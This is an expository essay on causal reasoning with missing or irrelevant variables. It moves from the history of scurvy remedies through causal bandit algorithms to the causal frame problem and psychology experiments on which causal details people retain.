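The governor recovers quickly because Halpern and colleagues stipulate that his backup beliefs are correct. They treat these beliefs as an analyst's description of how someone would react, not as ideas the person already has. Their framework therefore describes how people switch models but does not explain how they think of new variables. Backup beliefs can also be wrong, as when doctors who had lost faith in lime juice blamed scurvy on tainted meat.

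A false belief can persist if acting on it never produces a surprise. In the second example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never learns that the ritual is unnecessary. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the best action according to someone's beliefs produces results that leave those beliefs unchanged. A captain whose voyages never lasted more than three months could have been in the same position. His crew would drink lime juice and stay healthy, but they would have stayed healthy without it.

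If nothing happens by chance and the backup beliefs allow for the truth, beliefs must eventually settle, because each change of mind rules out at least one model and there are only finitely many. They can still settle on something false. If outcomes depend partly on chance, beliefs may never settle. Suppose a doctor is sure that one of two drugs cures 75% of patients and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both cure 50%. When the doctor prescribes the first drug, half the patients recover, which suggests that the second drug is the better one. The doctor switches, again sees half recover, eventually switches back, and continues switching between the two forever.

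Both theories allow any single result, so the doctor never has to give up both. But the full record contradicts each of them, because neither drug ever achieves 75%. The doctor could discover this by checking whether each theory fits the data, not just which one fits better.

Halpern and colleagues also consider people who suspect that they have missed something. Such a person estimates the probability s that an action will produce an inexplicable result, and the value v of discovering something unforeseen:

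```
value of action = s × v + (1 − s) × value according to current beliefs
```

Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 and can't surprise anyone. An unfamiliar one is worth 8 according to current beliefs, but has a 10% chance of revealing something worth 40. Its expected value is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2, so it is worth trying. But the 10% and the 40 are both guesses, and the person's models provide no way to calculate them.

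### Signs of a missing ancestor

The clearest sign that a model is missing a variable is a remedy that stops working when its source or preparation changes, even though its supposedly active property stays the same. Lime juice was still sour, so if acidity were the only link between the fruit and recovery, switching to limes should have made no difference. When such a switch does make a difference, the fruit must affect recovery through something other than acidity.

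Another sign of a missing variable is that several remedies work but have no known ingredient in common. Arctic surgeons noticed that preserved potatoes prevented scurvy when lemon juice failed. Anderson reports in *On the Recent Differences of Opinion as to the Cause of Scurvy* that in 1847 the physician Robert Christison showed that milk could cure some cases and credited casein, a milk protein. But lemons and potatoes contain no casein. An unknown substance present in all three foods would have explained more than acid or casein could.

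People can also hide the problem by finding a separate excuse for each failure. *Addenda to the Report of a Case of Scurvy* describes two polar explorers who took lime juice for similar symptoms. One improved quickly and the other did not, which the author suggested was because the second man was too anxious about his family and being attacked. Low spirits were already a familiar variable, so a new one seemed unnecessary.

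None of these signs is conclusive. The second explorer might have been sicker than he looked, or the difference might have been due to chance. The signs also reveal little about what the missing variable is. To learn more about it, an investigator can vary the source, age and preparation of a remedy separately, as Holst and Frølich did.

A modeller can safely stop at the goal variable's parents only if the list of parents is complete. If the navy had thought acidity was the only parent of recovery, it would have had no reason to record which fruit the juice came from. But the fruit was also an ancestor of vitamin C, so recording it would have helped predict which crews got scurvy, even before anyone knew why.

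## Learning by experiment which variables matter

Holst and Frølich could feed guinea pigs bad diets for as long as they needed to. A doctor can't do this with patients, because everyone who gets the worse treatment for the sake of the experiment misses out on the better one. The doctor has to find out which variables matter while keeping that loss as small as possible.

The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round an experimenter picks one of several actions and receives a reward, whose average depends on the action. Regret now means the reward lost over the whole experiment. If μₐ is the average reward of action a, and μ* is the highest average, then

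```
regret = Σₐ (μ* − μₐ) × (number of times the experimenter picks a)
```

Suppose one drug cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%. If 200 patients get the worse drug, about 20 fewer will be cured than with the better one. This loss is called regret. If an experimenter never settles on the better drug, regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With good methods, it grows only like the logarithm of the number of rounds. One such method, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, always picks the action whose average could plausibly be highest given the results so far.

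In a causal bandit, the actions are interventions on a causal graph. The experimenter sets some variables and leaves the rest alone. Ten yes-or-no variables allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 actions, since each variable can be set to yes, set to no, or left alone. Most of these actions are not worth trying, and the experimenter can use the graph to identify which ones.

### When the direct cause is the wrong target

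Consider a graph with one hidden variable, U:

```
X → Z → Y
Z ← U → Y
```

Every variable is 0 or 1, and Y is the reward. U is a fair coin flip, Z = X xor U, and Y = Z xor U, where "xor" gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. X is also a fair coin flip unless someone sets it.

| Action | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Set nothing | 0.5 |
| Set X = 0 | 0 |
| Set X = 1 | 1 |
| Set Z to either value | 0.5 |
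| Set both X and Z | 0.5 |

When X = 1, Z always differs from U, so Y is always 1. Setting Z directly stops it from responding to U, so Y is 1 only half the time. The best action is therefore to set X to 1, even though X is a more distant ancestor of Y than Z is.

In a medical example, U could be the patient's strain of a disease, Z the drug the doctors prescribe, and Y recovery, with two possible strains and two drugs. The doctors can identify the strain, but the experimenter has no record of it. X is the chart the doctors follow, which either pairs each strain with the right drug or swaps the two drugs. The experimenter can cure every patient by supplying the right chart, but only half of them by ordering the same drug for everyone.

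*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses the graph to cut the nine possible actions to four, without knowing the formulas. Once Z is set, setting X makes no difference, so the four actions that set both are redundant. Setting nothing is also unnecessary, because the better of setting X = 0 and setting X = 1 must do at least as well. X shares no hidden cause with Y, so the average reward when X varies naturally is a weighted average of the rewards from those two actions.

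That leaves two ways to set X and two ways to set Z, and the graph can't narrow the choice further. If the reward were Z + U, setting Z = 1 would earn 1.5 on average, while setting X to either value would earn 1.

### Which ancestors can be worth setting

Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits*, worked out the general rule for an experimenter who knows the graph but not the probabilities. They begin with minimal intervention sets, which contain no redundant variables. Each variable in such a set must have a path of arrows to the reward that avoids the other variables in the set. {X, Z} is not minimal because X can reach Y only through Z. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) extends the definition to several rewards by requiring such a path from each variable to at least one of them.

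If the reward shares no hidden cause with any of its ancestors, the experimenter need only consider setting all its parents. Whichever variables the experimenter sets, the average reward is a weighted average of the rewards that different parent values would give on average, so setting the parents to their best values is at least as good. This argument fails in the coin example because seeing Z = 1 gives evidence about U, but setting Z = 1 does not.

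With hidden causes, several sets may be worth trying. Lee and Bareinboim call a minimal set "possibly optimal" if it beats every other minimal set for some probabilities that fit the graph. Their procedure finds all such sets:

1. Discard every variable that isn't an ancestor of the reward.
2. Start a "territory" containing only the reward. Add any variable that shares a hidden cause with a member, then add the descendants of all members. Repeat until the territory stops growing.
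3. Find the territory's "border", which consists of the parents of its members that lie outside it. The border is a possibly optimal set.
4. Cut all the arrows into some chosen variables, including arrows from hidden causes, and repeat the first three steps. Doing this for every choice of variables finds all the possibly optimal sets.

In the coin example, the territory is {Y, Z} and the border is {X}. Cutting the arrows into Z shrinks the territory to {Y}, and the border becomes {Z}. Setting the border variables leaves the effects of the hidden causes inside the territory intact, so those effects can combine, which is how X = 1 produced a perfect score.

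Lee and Bareinboim also work through a larger graph:

```
S → W → Y
T → X → Y
T → Y
Z → X
Hidden causes: one shared by W and X, one shared by Z and Y
```

The territory starts with Y and expands to include Z, which shares a hidden cause with Y, then X, which is a descendant of Z, and W, which shares a hidden cause with X. The border is {S, T}. If the experimenter cuts the arrows into W, W drops out of the territory and the border becomes {T, W}. Cutting the arrows into X leaves Z with no route to Y, which gives the border {T, W, X}. Cutting the arrows into Z gives the same border. With yes-or-no variables, these three borders allow 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 of the 243 possible actions. The algorithm skips sets of variables that would only repeat earlier borders, so it examines four graphs here instead of checking all 32 sets.

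The empty set, which means intervening on nothing, can also be possibly optimal. Suppose only the doctors can identify each patient's strain, and they already prescribe the right drug for it. If the experimenter dictates the drug instead, outcomes can only get worse.

Lee and Bareinboim compared four ways of choosing which actions to try, repeating each simulation 300 times. Each cell below gives the number of actions, followed by the average regret:

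| Actions tried | Four variables, no hidden causes (1,000 rounds) | Same graph as the coin example (1,000 rounds) | Larger graph above (10,000 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly optimal sets | 4; 3 | 4; 16 | 16; 91 |
| All minimal sets | 49; 48 | 5; 21 | 75; 472 |
| Every combination | 81; 72 | 9; 43 | 243; 1,469 |
| Set every variable at once | 16; 12 | 4; 272 | 32; 2,785 |

Setting every variable at once did reasonably well in the simulation without hidden causes. In the other two, it never used the best action, because that action required leaving some variables alone. In the larger graph, searching only the possibly optimal sets cut regret about sixteenfold compared with trying every combination, roughly matching the drop in inferior actions from 242 to 15. These results assume that the experimenter has the right graph.

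An experimenter can sometimes get information about a hidden cause from what people would have chosen anyway. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a casino example from 2015 in which hidden factors affect both which of two machines a gambler prefers and whether it pays out. Gamblers win 15% of the time on the machine they prefer, but 30% on either machine if someone else picks it for them. If gamblers prefer each machine equally often, they must win 45% of the time on the one they don't prefer, since 15% and 45% average to 30%. Gamblers therefore do best by playing the machine they don't prefer. Their preference is a proxy for the hidden factors, and a method that ignores it would rate the machines equally and win 30% of the time instead of 45%.

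### What to learn when the graph is unknown

An experimenter who doesn't know the graph could try every action, but 20 yes-or-no variables allow about 3.5 billion. Another option is to spend some rounds learning the graph and then experiment only on the possibly optimal sets. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) shows that the experimenter needs to learn only the reward's ancestors, the arrows among them and some of the hidden causes.

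The experimenter must look for hidden causes shared by the reward and each of its ancestors. Someone who missed U in the coin example would conclude that only Z was worth setting and would lose half a point every round. A hidden cause shared by two ancestors matters only if it could change one of the territories. In an example with three variables, five sets are possibly optimal. An experimenter who misses the hidden cause shared by V₂ and the reward finds only three of them, one who misses the cause shared by V₁ and V₂ finds four, and one who misses the cause shared by V₁ and V₃ still finds all five.

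To find ancestors, the experimenter sets one variable and checks whether another's probabilities change. Repeating this while holding random selections of other variables fixed shows which effects are direct. To detect a hidden cause, the experimenter compares what happens when a variable is observed to have a value with what happens when it is set to that value. In the coin example, the experimenter can detect U by holding X at 1, because Y is then 1 in every round where Z happens to be 1, but in only half the rounds where they set Z to 1.

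The number of trials depends on the smallest effect the experimenter needs to detect. In their simulations, Elahi and colleagues assumed that every real effect changes some probability by at least 0.01, and that every value of a variable occurs at least 5% of the time. If a 1% chance of each kind of error is allowed, their formulas require about 535,000 trials at each setting to test whether one yes-or-no variable is an ancestor of another. Testing for a hidden cause takes about 21 million. By comparison, the largest of the HDL drug trials had about 30,000 patients. If the smallest effects were 0.1, both tests would need a hundredth as many trials.

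Skipping unnecessary tests for hidden causes is therefore valuable. With ten ancestors, the experimenter may need between 10 and 55 of these tests, depending on the graph. On random graphs with 10 to 20 variables, partial discovery needed fewer trials than finding every hidden cause, though the advantage shrank when hidden causes were common. The simulations still ran for around 100 million rounds, and learning the graph took far longer than finding the best action afterwards.

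In general, the effort needed to learn the graph grows only polynomially with the number of variables. But the number of possibly optimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of ancestors, so the second stage can still be slow.

Elahi and colleagues also assume that effects never cancel exactly, but their own coin example violates this assumption. Because U is a fair coin, setting Z to 0 or 1 leaves Y at 50–50, so the first test would not detect that Z is an ancestor of Y. The mistake is harmless here because the test still finds X, the right variable to set. If U were 1 only 40% of the time, setting Z = 1 would make Y equal 1 in 60% of rounds, and the test would detect Z.

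### Finding the best action without finding its causes

If there are no hidden causes, learning the graph can be a waste of effort. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2025) shows that an experimenter who can set many variables at once may do worse by first identifying the reward's parents and then experimenting only on them than by skipping the identification step.

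Suppose 3 of 20 yes-or-no variables affect the reward directly, and the experimenter doesn't know which. There are about a million ways to set all 20, but a random setting has a 1 in 8 chance of giving those three their best values. Among 30 random settings, there is a 98% chance that at least one does so. The experimenter can run the UCB rule on those 30 and will probably find a best action without learning which three variables mattered.

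Learning the parents can conflict with earning rewards. In one construction, every variable stays at 0 until the experimenter intervenes, and the reward is 1 only when the experimenter sets all the parents to 1. This also turns every other variable to 1, so the best action doesn't reveal which variables produced the reward. To find out, the experimenter has to try actions that earn no reward. The conflict is weaker when variables also change by themselves, because an experimenter using the best action can then see that some changes don't affect the reward.

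In simulations with eight variables and one parent, practical versions of the random-settings method had less than a twentieth of the regret of a method that looked for the parent first. The basic method needs to know the number of parents to decide how many settings to draw. Another version works without this number, but has a weaker guarantee when there are several parents. Both versions can fail when there are hidden causes. In the coin example, an experimenter who set both X and Z would never do better than half.

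The shortcut also produces a recipe with 20 ingredients, 17 of which may be useless. A farmer who can change only one thing per season needs to know which one to change. *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* (Zhao and Zhou, 2025) studies this problem for linear models, using the example of a farmer choosing between temperature, moisture and soil nutrients. When the farmer can set only one variable, the best choice may not be a direct cause of the yield, even if there are no hidden causes. For example, if one unit of warmth raised both moisture and nutrients by one unit, and one unit of either raised the yield by one unit, then one unit of warmth would raise the yield by two.

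Experiments are expensive, but the farmer may have years of ordinary records. As in the medical studies, it is hard to know which variables to adjust for. Zhao and Zhou estimate each effect twice, once from a few experiments and once from the records after adjusting for a candidate set of variables. They reject the set if the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. If the two estimates agree, the records can make the estimate of the effect more precise.

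With enough past records and no hidden causes, the guaranteed limit on regret hardly depends on the number of possible actions, K. The limit for a standard bandit method grows in proportion to √K, so with 100 variables it would be about ten times as high, even if every record were an experiment. Hidden causes reduce the benefit because they leave some variables without a valid adjustment set, and the farmer can study those only by experiment.

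Even when records fit several graphs, they can also rule out actions before any experiment starts. Suppose that in the records, A and B are each correlated with Y but are independent of each other once Y is known. Then Y can't be a collider, so A and B can't both be causes of Y. It's therefore never necessary to set both at once, which removes four of the nine possible actions. Park and Lee give an algorithm that finds every set that could be optimal in at least one graph that fits the records, and the resulting list always includes a best action. They also give a counterexample to one of their 2025 theorems about which sets contain no redundant variables. Finding a simple graphical test for whether a set contains redundant variables remains an open problem.

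### A fixed list and permission to experiment

All these methods need a list of variables from the start. Experiments can reveal that two listed variables share a hidden cause, but the experimenter can't set a variable that isn't on the list, such as vitamin C in the navy's case. The methods also assume that each action's average reward stays the same from round to round. If it changes, the experimenter may have to repeat much of the work.

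The experimenter must also be able to set the variables. Researchers can't make people smoke or change a patient's age. Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables*, study experiments with such restrictions. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define both minimal sets and possibly optimal sets using only variables the experimenter can set.

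When some variables are forbidden, the original list of actions may omit the best remaining one, so crossing those variables off the list is not enough. Suppose that the experimenter in the coin example can't control X, which happens to be 1 for 90% of patients. The original analysis rejected setting nothing only because setting X was always at least as good. Setting nothing now cures 90% of patients, whereas setting Z, which is still on the original list, would cure 50%.

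## Which variables people keep in mind

The experimenters in a causal bandit start with a list of variables, but people in everyday life don't. The ancestor criterion doesn't give them a short list either, because almost everything is an ancestor of almost anything if you trace causes back far enough. Tonight's road accidents depend on the rain, but also on the phone call that made one driver leave late, the roadworks that sent another down the wrong street, and the fact that each driver's grandparents met.

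People can answer questions about accidents in seconds, setting aside most of what they know about causes. The causal frame problem is the question of how they do this. It is a special case of an older problem in philosophy, which Clark Glymour summed up in 1987 by asking, "what is the relevant stuff for the task?"

### Trading accuracy against effort

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, suggest that people should accept a less accurate model if it saves enough effort. Suppose everything a person knows about causes forms one enormous graph, which gives probabilities P. A submodel keeps only some of the variables and gives probabilities P*. The best submodel is the one that minimises

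```
KL(P ‖ P*) + cost(P*)

where KL(P ‖ P*) = Σₓ P(x) log₂ ( P(x) / P*(x) )
```

The sum runs over the possible answers to the person's question, given what they have observed. It measures the submodel's error in bits, and is zero if the submodel gives the right probabilities. The effort of using the submodel could be counted as a fixed amount for each variable. Any variable that the evidence d-separates from the question should be dropped, since this saves effort without reducing accuracy. But trading accuracy against effort can also mean dropping a variable that matters a little, which the ancestor criterion would keep.

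In one of their examples, you see Mary wearing cycling gloves and wonder whether she has her bicycle with her:

```
Going cycling → Has bicycle
Going cycling → Wearing cycling gloves ← Lost usual gloves
```

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Mary is going cycling and, independently, a 50% chance that she has lost her usual gloves. Either would make her wear the cycling gloves, and if she is going cycling she has her bicycle. There is also a 5% chance of her wearing the gloves, or having the bicycle, for no particular reason. The full model then gives a 67.3% chance that she has the bicycle. If you forget that she might have lost her other gloves, you get 95.5%. The error is 0.59 bits, so the lost gloves belong in the model only if thinking about them costs less than that. (Like leaf disease on the farm, they matter only because they are a cause of the evidence.)

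How much the error matters depends on what you do with the answer. If you only need to guess yes or no, you will say yes with either model and be right 67.3% of the time. If you would act only when at least 80% sure, using the smaller model will make you act when you shouldn't.

The smaller model can even produce more accurate guesses than the full one. If you imagine one scenario at random from the full model and report whether it includes a bicycle, you are right 0.673² + 0.327² = 56% of the time. With the smaller model you are right 66% of the time, because it exaggerates the probabilities and so you give the more probable answer more often. Over about seven million combinations of probabilities for this graph, leaving out the lost gloves caused an average error of only 0.06 bits and lowered the accuracy of guessing from one scenario by about 2 percentage points.

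### Finding a small model without searching the large one

Calculating a submodel's error requires the full model's answer, but having that answer would make the submodel unnecessary. Icard and Goodman admit that they take a "god's eye" view, which leaves open how the mind finds the right submodel.

Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017), in *The Causal Frame Problem*, object to the idea of first finding what is relevant and then reasoning about it. Even the relevant part of someone's knowledge may be enormous or infinite, in which case they would never start reasoning.

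Another of Icard and Goodman's examples shows how this can happen. Each day the air pressure is high or low, and there is a 90% chance that it will be the same the next day. High pressure brings sun 80% of the time, and low pressure brings clouds 80% of the time. You can see the sky but not the pressure, and you want to predict tomorrow's pressure. If you knew today's pressure, earlier days would tell you nothing more. Since you don't, every earlier day's sky adds a little evidence, so the relevant submodel includes infinitely many past days. But when Icard and Goodman calculated the best model with a penalty of 0.02 bits per day, it never covered more than three days, even when they raised the chance of the pressure staying the same above 90%.

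Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos show how someone could discover this without looking through the whole past. You start from the question and work backward one step at a time. The true answer is a weighted average of the answers you would get for each possible state of the earliest variables you have reached, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. If every day so far has been sunny, the chance of high pressure tomorrow has these limits:

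| Earliest pressure considered | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10% | 90% |
| Yesterday's | 35% | 88% |
| The day before yesterday's | 64% | 87% |

After three steps you can forecast high pressure, whatever the pressure was before that. The exact answer is 87%.

This method requires people to remember roughly when things happen, so they can tell whether something they haven't yet recalled comes before everything they have. There is some evidence that people have expectations about the delay between a cause and its effect. The method limits how far back people search, but each step still brings in all of a variable's direct causes, and a road accident can have a great many.

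### What people forget about blocks and ramps

Both papers are theoretical. In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people lose track of details that their goal doesn't require.

In the first experiment, 482 people in four groups learned to predict which blocks would switch on a machine. The blocks were black or white, and either cubes or cylinders. For a typical participant, every cube worked and colour made no difference. After 16 predictions, the experimenters unexpectedly asked participants which of four pictures they had just seen. Only 45% chose correctly. Another 30% chose the block with the right shape but the wrong colour, roughly twice as many as chose the right colour but the wrong shape. This difference was statistically significant among people who had not seen the result of the last trial (p = 0.01), but not quite among those who had (p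 = 0.06).

People who saw only two trials, and so had little chance to learn the rule, remembered the last block better than people who had 16 trials with feedback. They were right 75% of the time if the block had switched on the machine and 57% if it had not, compared with 52% and 38%. The number of trials can't fully explain this difference, although some people who had 16 may have confused the last trial with an earlier one. A fourth group also had 16 trials, with a rule that depended on both shape and colour, and remembered the block about as well as the two-trial group (77% and 57%).

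In the second experiment, 359 people made predictions about a cube sliding down a ramp. The cube could stop in any of four positions, with a finish line between the second and third. For a typical participant, the cube's colour determined whether it crossed the line, and the ramp's colour determined only which of the two positions on that side it reached. Participants practised predicting whether the cube would cross. The researchers then asked them exactly where it would stop.

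When the right answer was next to the line, an estimated 90% of wrong answers were still on the correct side of it. The participants had seen each combination of cube and ramp four times, but they mostly remembered whether the cube crossed the line. For another group, the researchers moved the line by one position, so that both colours mattered. People in this group who misplaced a cube that had stopped in the second position now tended to put it in the third instead of the first.

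People who had seen each combination only once were expected to show no such pattern, but 73% of their wrong answers were on the correct side. Perhaps four trials were enough to learn the rule. The expected mistake was not reliably more common than its opposite when the line had moved and the cube stopped in the third position.

The ancestor criterion would also drop the ramp's colour in the original version, because the colour affects where the cube stops but not whether it crosses. Leaving out the colour caused the participants problems only when the goal changed.

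In the earlier experiments, people might have learned only an association, such as "red cubes cross", without any idea of what moves a cube. In the third experiment, 239 people saw pictures of the cube before and after it moved, but not the movement itself. The ramp faced the finish line for half of them and faced away for the others, so in the second case the cube had somehow gone up the slope and over the top. Everyone then predicted what would happen on ramps facing in each direction.

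| Answers consistent with | Ramp faced the line (120 people) | Ramp faced away (119 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes slide downhill | 95 | 7 |
| Something pushes cubes toward the line | 6 | 27 |
| Ramps propel cubes uphill | 0 | 45 |
| None of these throughout | 19 | 40 |

The researchers compared two statistical models of these predictions. One assumed that people infer one of the three causal stories in the table, and the other assumed that they associate features with outcomes. Both fitted well overall, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.96, although the feature-based model used 16 adjustable numbers and the causal one only 7. Stronger evidence for the causal model comes from people trained on the backward ramp, who disagreed about which way cubes would go once the ramp was turned round. The causal model predicts this disagreement because the two remaining stories give opposite answers. The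 feature-based model predicts a mirror image of what people saw in training. An extra term for the direction of the new ramp could probably fix the fit, but the model would still give no reason to expect the disagreement.

The three stories came from the researchers, though. A third of the people trained on the backward ramp followed none of them consistently. Shin and colleagues also acknowledge that their model doesn't address how people choose which variables to include. It assumes people have already learned what to pay attention to.

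### The value of lost detail

Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, do offer a rule for choosing. They measure how much a set of causes C reveals about an effect E when somebody sets the causes:

```
CMI(C, E) = Σ q(c) P(e | do(c)) log₂ ( P(e | do(c)) / P(e) )
```

Here q(c) is the probability of each intervention, and the sum runs over all values of c and e. The information lost by simplifying a model is the CMI of the detailed causes minus the CMI of the simpler ones. The formula is the same whether the modeller drops a variable or merges some of its values, so it applies both to choosing which variables to include and to choosing how finely to measure them.

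However, lost information doesn't always matter. Its value is the value of observing the detailed variables minus the value of observing the simpler ones. In the farm example, leaving out the disease loses information worth 36 cents to a farmer who looks at the leaves. The amount of information lost and its value agree for someone who only wants to predict the probability of the effect and is rewarded for accuracy by a logarithmic score, but they can differ for anyone with a practical decision to make.

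Participants in the first experiment read about an invented insect that develops blue wings in a warm tank. They rated two statements for use in a summary, one saying that a warm tank causes blue wings and the other that a warm, humid tank does. Blue wings appeared in 70% of insects from warm, dry tanks. The 450 participants were in three groups, which saw different figures for humid tanks. In the group that saw 70% for humid tanks too, 36% strictly preferred the simpler statement. The share was 21% in the group that saw 85%, and 10% in the group that saw 98%. In a second experiment, with 483 people and larger differences, the corresponding shares were 39%, 10% and 2%. Dropping a variable and merging its values had similar effects.

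In the fourth experiment, people chose which headache medicines to stock in a pharmacy. One ingredient came in two types. Type 1 helped 85% or 98% of patients, depending on the version, and Type 2 helped 70%. If the manager wanted every medicine that helped at least half of patients, the type didn't matter because both qualified, but if the threshold was 80%, it did matter because only Type 1 qualified.

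With the lower threshold, people rated the statement about the ingredient in general about as highly as the one about Type 1. With the higher threshold, they clearly preferred the statement about Type 1. This supports the idea that people care about lost detail mainly when it could change a decision. But with the lower threshold they didn't prefer the simpler, general statement, so they seem to tolerate useless detail more than they avoid it. The analysis covered 372 people and excluded 408 who failed comprehension checks. That is a large exclusion, but the pattern was similar with everyone included.

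People might leave a detail out of a summary for the reader's sake but still remember it, so in the fifth experiment, 400 people described what they had learned in their own words, without the data in front of them. Again, they distinguished between the types more often when the difference mattered. In the sixth, 202 people playing a game could buy either a note that ranked five healing plants by strength or one that showed only that mushrooms were stronger than flowers. Charging an extra 20 coins for the detailed note cut the odds of buying it to about a tenth, while larger differences between the plants roughly tripled the odds. A supplementary version with 182 people confirmed the effect of price but found no significant effect of the value lost by using the simpler note, so the evidence for that second effect is mixed.

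### Choosing a level of detail while learning

The pharmacists knew in advance what decision they would have to make, but people who are still learning how something works have to choose how closely to look before they know what will matter.

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose a measure called representational empowerment. In research on artificial agents, "empowerment" means how many different future states an agent can reliably bring about by acting. Dai and colleagues apply the idea to changes an agent makes to its own model. In practice, they compare models by the goals the agent can achieve with them:

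```
empowerment = max I(changes to the model ; goals achieved afterwards)
```

I denotes mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing provides about another. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the changes. An agent that can reliably produce four models has an empowerment of 2 bits if each model achieves a different set of goals, but zero if all four achieve the same goals, however different the models look.

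In one experiment, 70 people worked out how flasks in an alchemy game affected one another. At each step they changed one property of a flask, such as its temperature, and chose whether to see the results on a coarse, medium or fine scale, with two, four or eight levels respectively. They then had to bring certain properties to target values. They chose the medium scale in 43% of decisions, the fine scale in 38% and the coarse scale in 19%. Between the first and last of four tasks, the medium scale's share rose from 35% to 46%, while the coarse scale's fell from 25% to 17%. So people were not just minimising effort, which would have led them to choose the coarse scale.

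People who used the medium scale more also achieved more goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24, accounting for about 6% of the variation between people) and may not be causal. More capable participants might both prefer the medium scale and do better for other reasons. When the researchers compared tasks done by the same person, using the medium scale more than usual had no reliable benefit.

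The researchers also simulated learners that followed an assigned rule for choosing the scale, or level of detail. When the medium scale was best, learners that used representational empowerment recovered the causal graph on new tasks with an average accuracy of 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for learners that chose the scale at random. This shows that the rule can help a simulated learner, but not that people follow it. In the main analysis, the rule predicted people's choice of scale better than the alternatives did, but its typical improvement across 12 versions of the analysis was close to zero. Habit was a much stronger influence, as people kept the same scale on 67% of steps.

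Dai and colleagues also prove that the best model excludes any part whose addition never changes the number of goals achieved, whatever else is in the model. They assume that a model scores one point for each goal it allows the agent to achieve, minus a small penalty for each of its parts, so removing such a part raises the score. In their causal task, this result covers every variable that is not on any path from something the agent can change to a goal, provided that the score depends only on whether such a path exists.

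This excludes more variables than the ancestor criterion does. If the riverside town's planner can control only the street lights, the planner would leave out rain even though it causes accidents, because rain isn't on any path from the lights to accidents.

The proviso is important, though, because the shortcut of checking paths can discard variables that matter to the goal. Soil moisture isn't on the path from watering to cost either, but a farmer who left it out couldn't tell which fields to water. The farmer's score depends on choosing the right action, not just on being able to affect the cost. The theorem itself would keep soil moisture if knowing it allowed the farmer to achieve another goal, such as staying within a budget. The shortcut would also discard the severity of a patient's disease, which is on no path from drug to death but confounds the hospital's records. The people in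 the alchemy game didn't have to worry about confounding, because they set the flasks themselves.

Pruning also depends on having the right list of goals. In another experiment, a language model invented concepts for a program that moved objects around a grid, and the program kept those that helped with practice goals. None of these goals involved the relative positions of objects, so the concept "next to" could not help with any of them. The program succeeded less than 15% of the time on a new task that required placing objects side by side. Every other method in the comparison also failed at it.

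### Neglecting other causes

The experiments so far mostly show people leaving out variables they don't need. Psychologists have also found people leaving out direct causes of what they are trying to predict.

Suppose oversleeping is enough to make Tom late for work half the time, and there is independently a 40% chance that something else, such as traffic, will make him late. If he oversleeps, the chance that he is late is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. Someone who forgets about the other causes would say 50%. Icard and Goodman report that participants in experiments by Fernbach and colleagues (2011) consistently gave estimates that were too low in this way. They did take other causes into account when they reasoned from an effect back to its cause.

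Icard and Goodman think this difference makes sense, because ignoring a cause leads to smaller errors in prediction, so that is the better place to save effort. If Tom oversleeps on a fifth of days, the chance that he overslept on a day when he is late is about 30%. Someone who forgets about traffic and thinks only oversleeping could make him late would put it at 100%. That is an error of 70 points when reasoning backward from lateness to oversleeping, compared with 20 points when reasoning forward from oversleeping to lateness. Averaged over many probabilities, the errors were 1.74 bits backward (allowing a 1% chance of the effect with no cause) and 0.36 bits forward.

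This defence assumes that people calculate fairly exactly with whatever model they use. If someone instead guesses from a single imagined scenario, neglecting other causes does more harm on average when predicting, so the argument would support the opposite of what people do. But in the example of Mary's gloves, the smaller model helped only because the person guessed from a single scenario, so the two arguments need different assumptions about how people reason.

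Ignoring other causes can be a bad mistake in a particular case, even if it is sensible on average. Fernbach and Rehder (2013) found, according to Icard and Goodman, that people still did this when it made their predictions badly wrong, and that forgetfulness did not seem to be the reason. Icard and Goodman suggest, but had not tested, that people may decide how much to include based on the general type of question, without checking how inaccurate the omission will make their answer.

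Some participants may also have understood the question differently. Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos cite Cummins (2014), who argued that when people are asked what will happen given a cause, they think they are being asked what that cause would do alone. If so, 50% is the right answer about Tom. When Cummins reworded the question more clearly, people's estimates moved closer to the correct figure. In a separate experiment by Meder and colleagues (2014), people took other causes into account when predicting.
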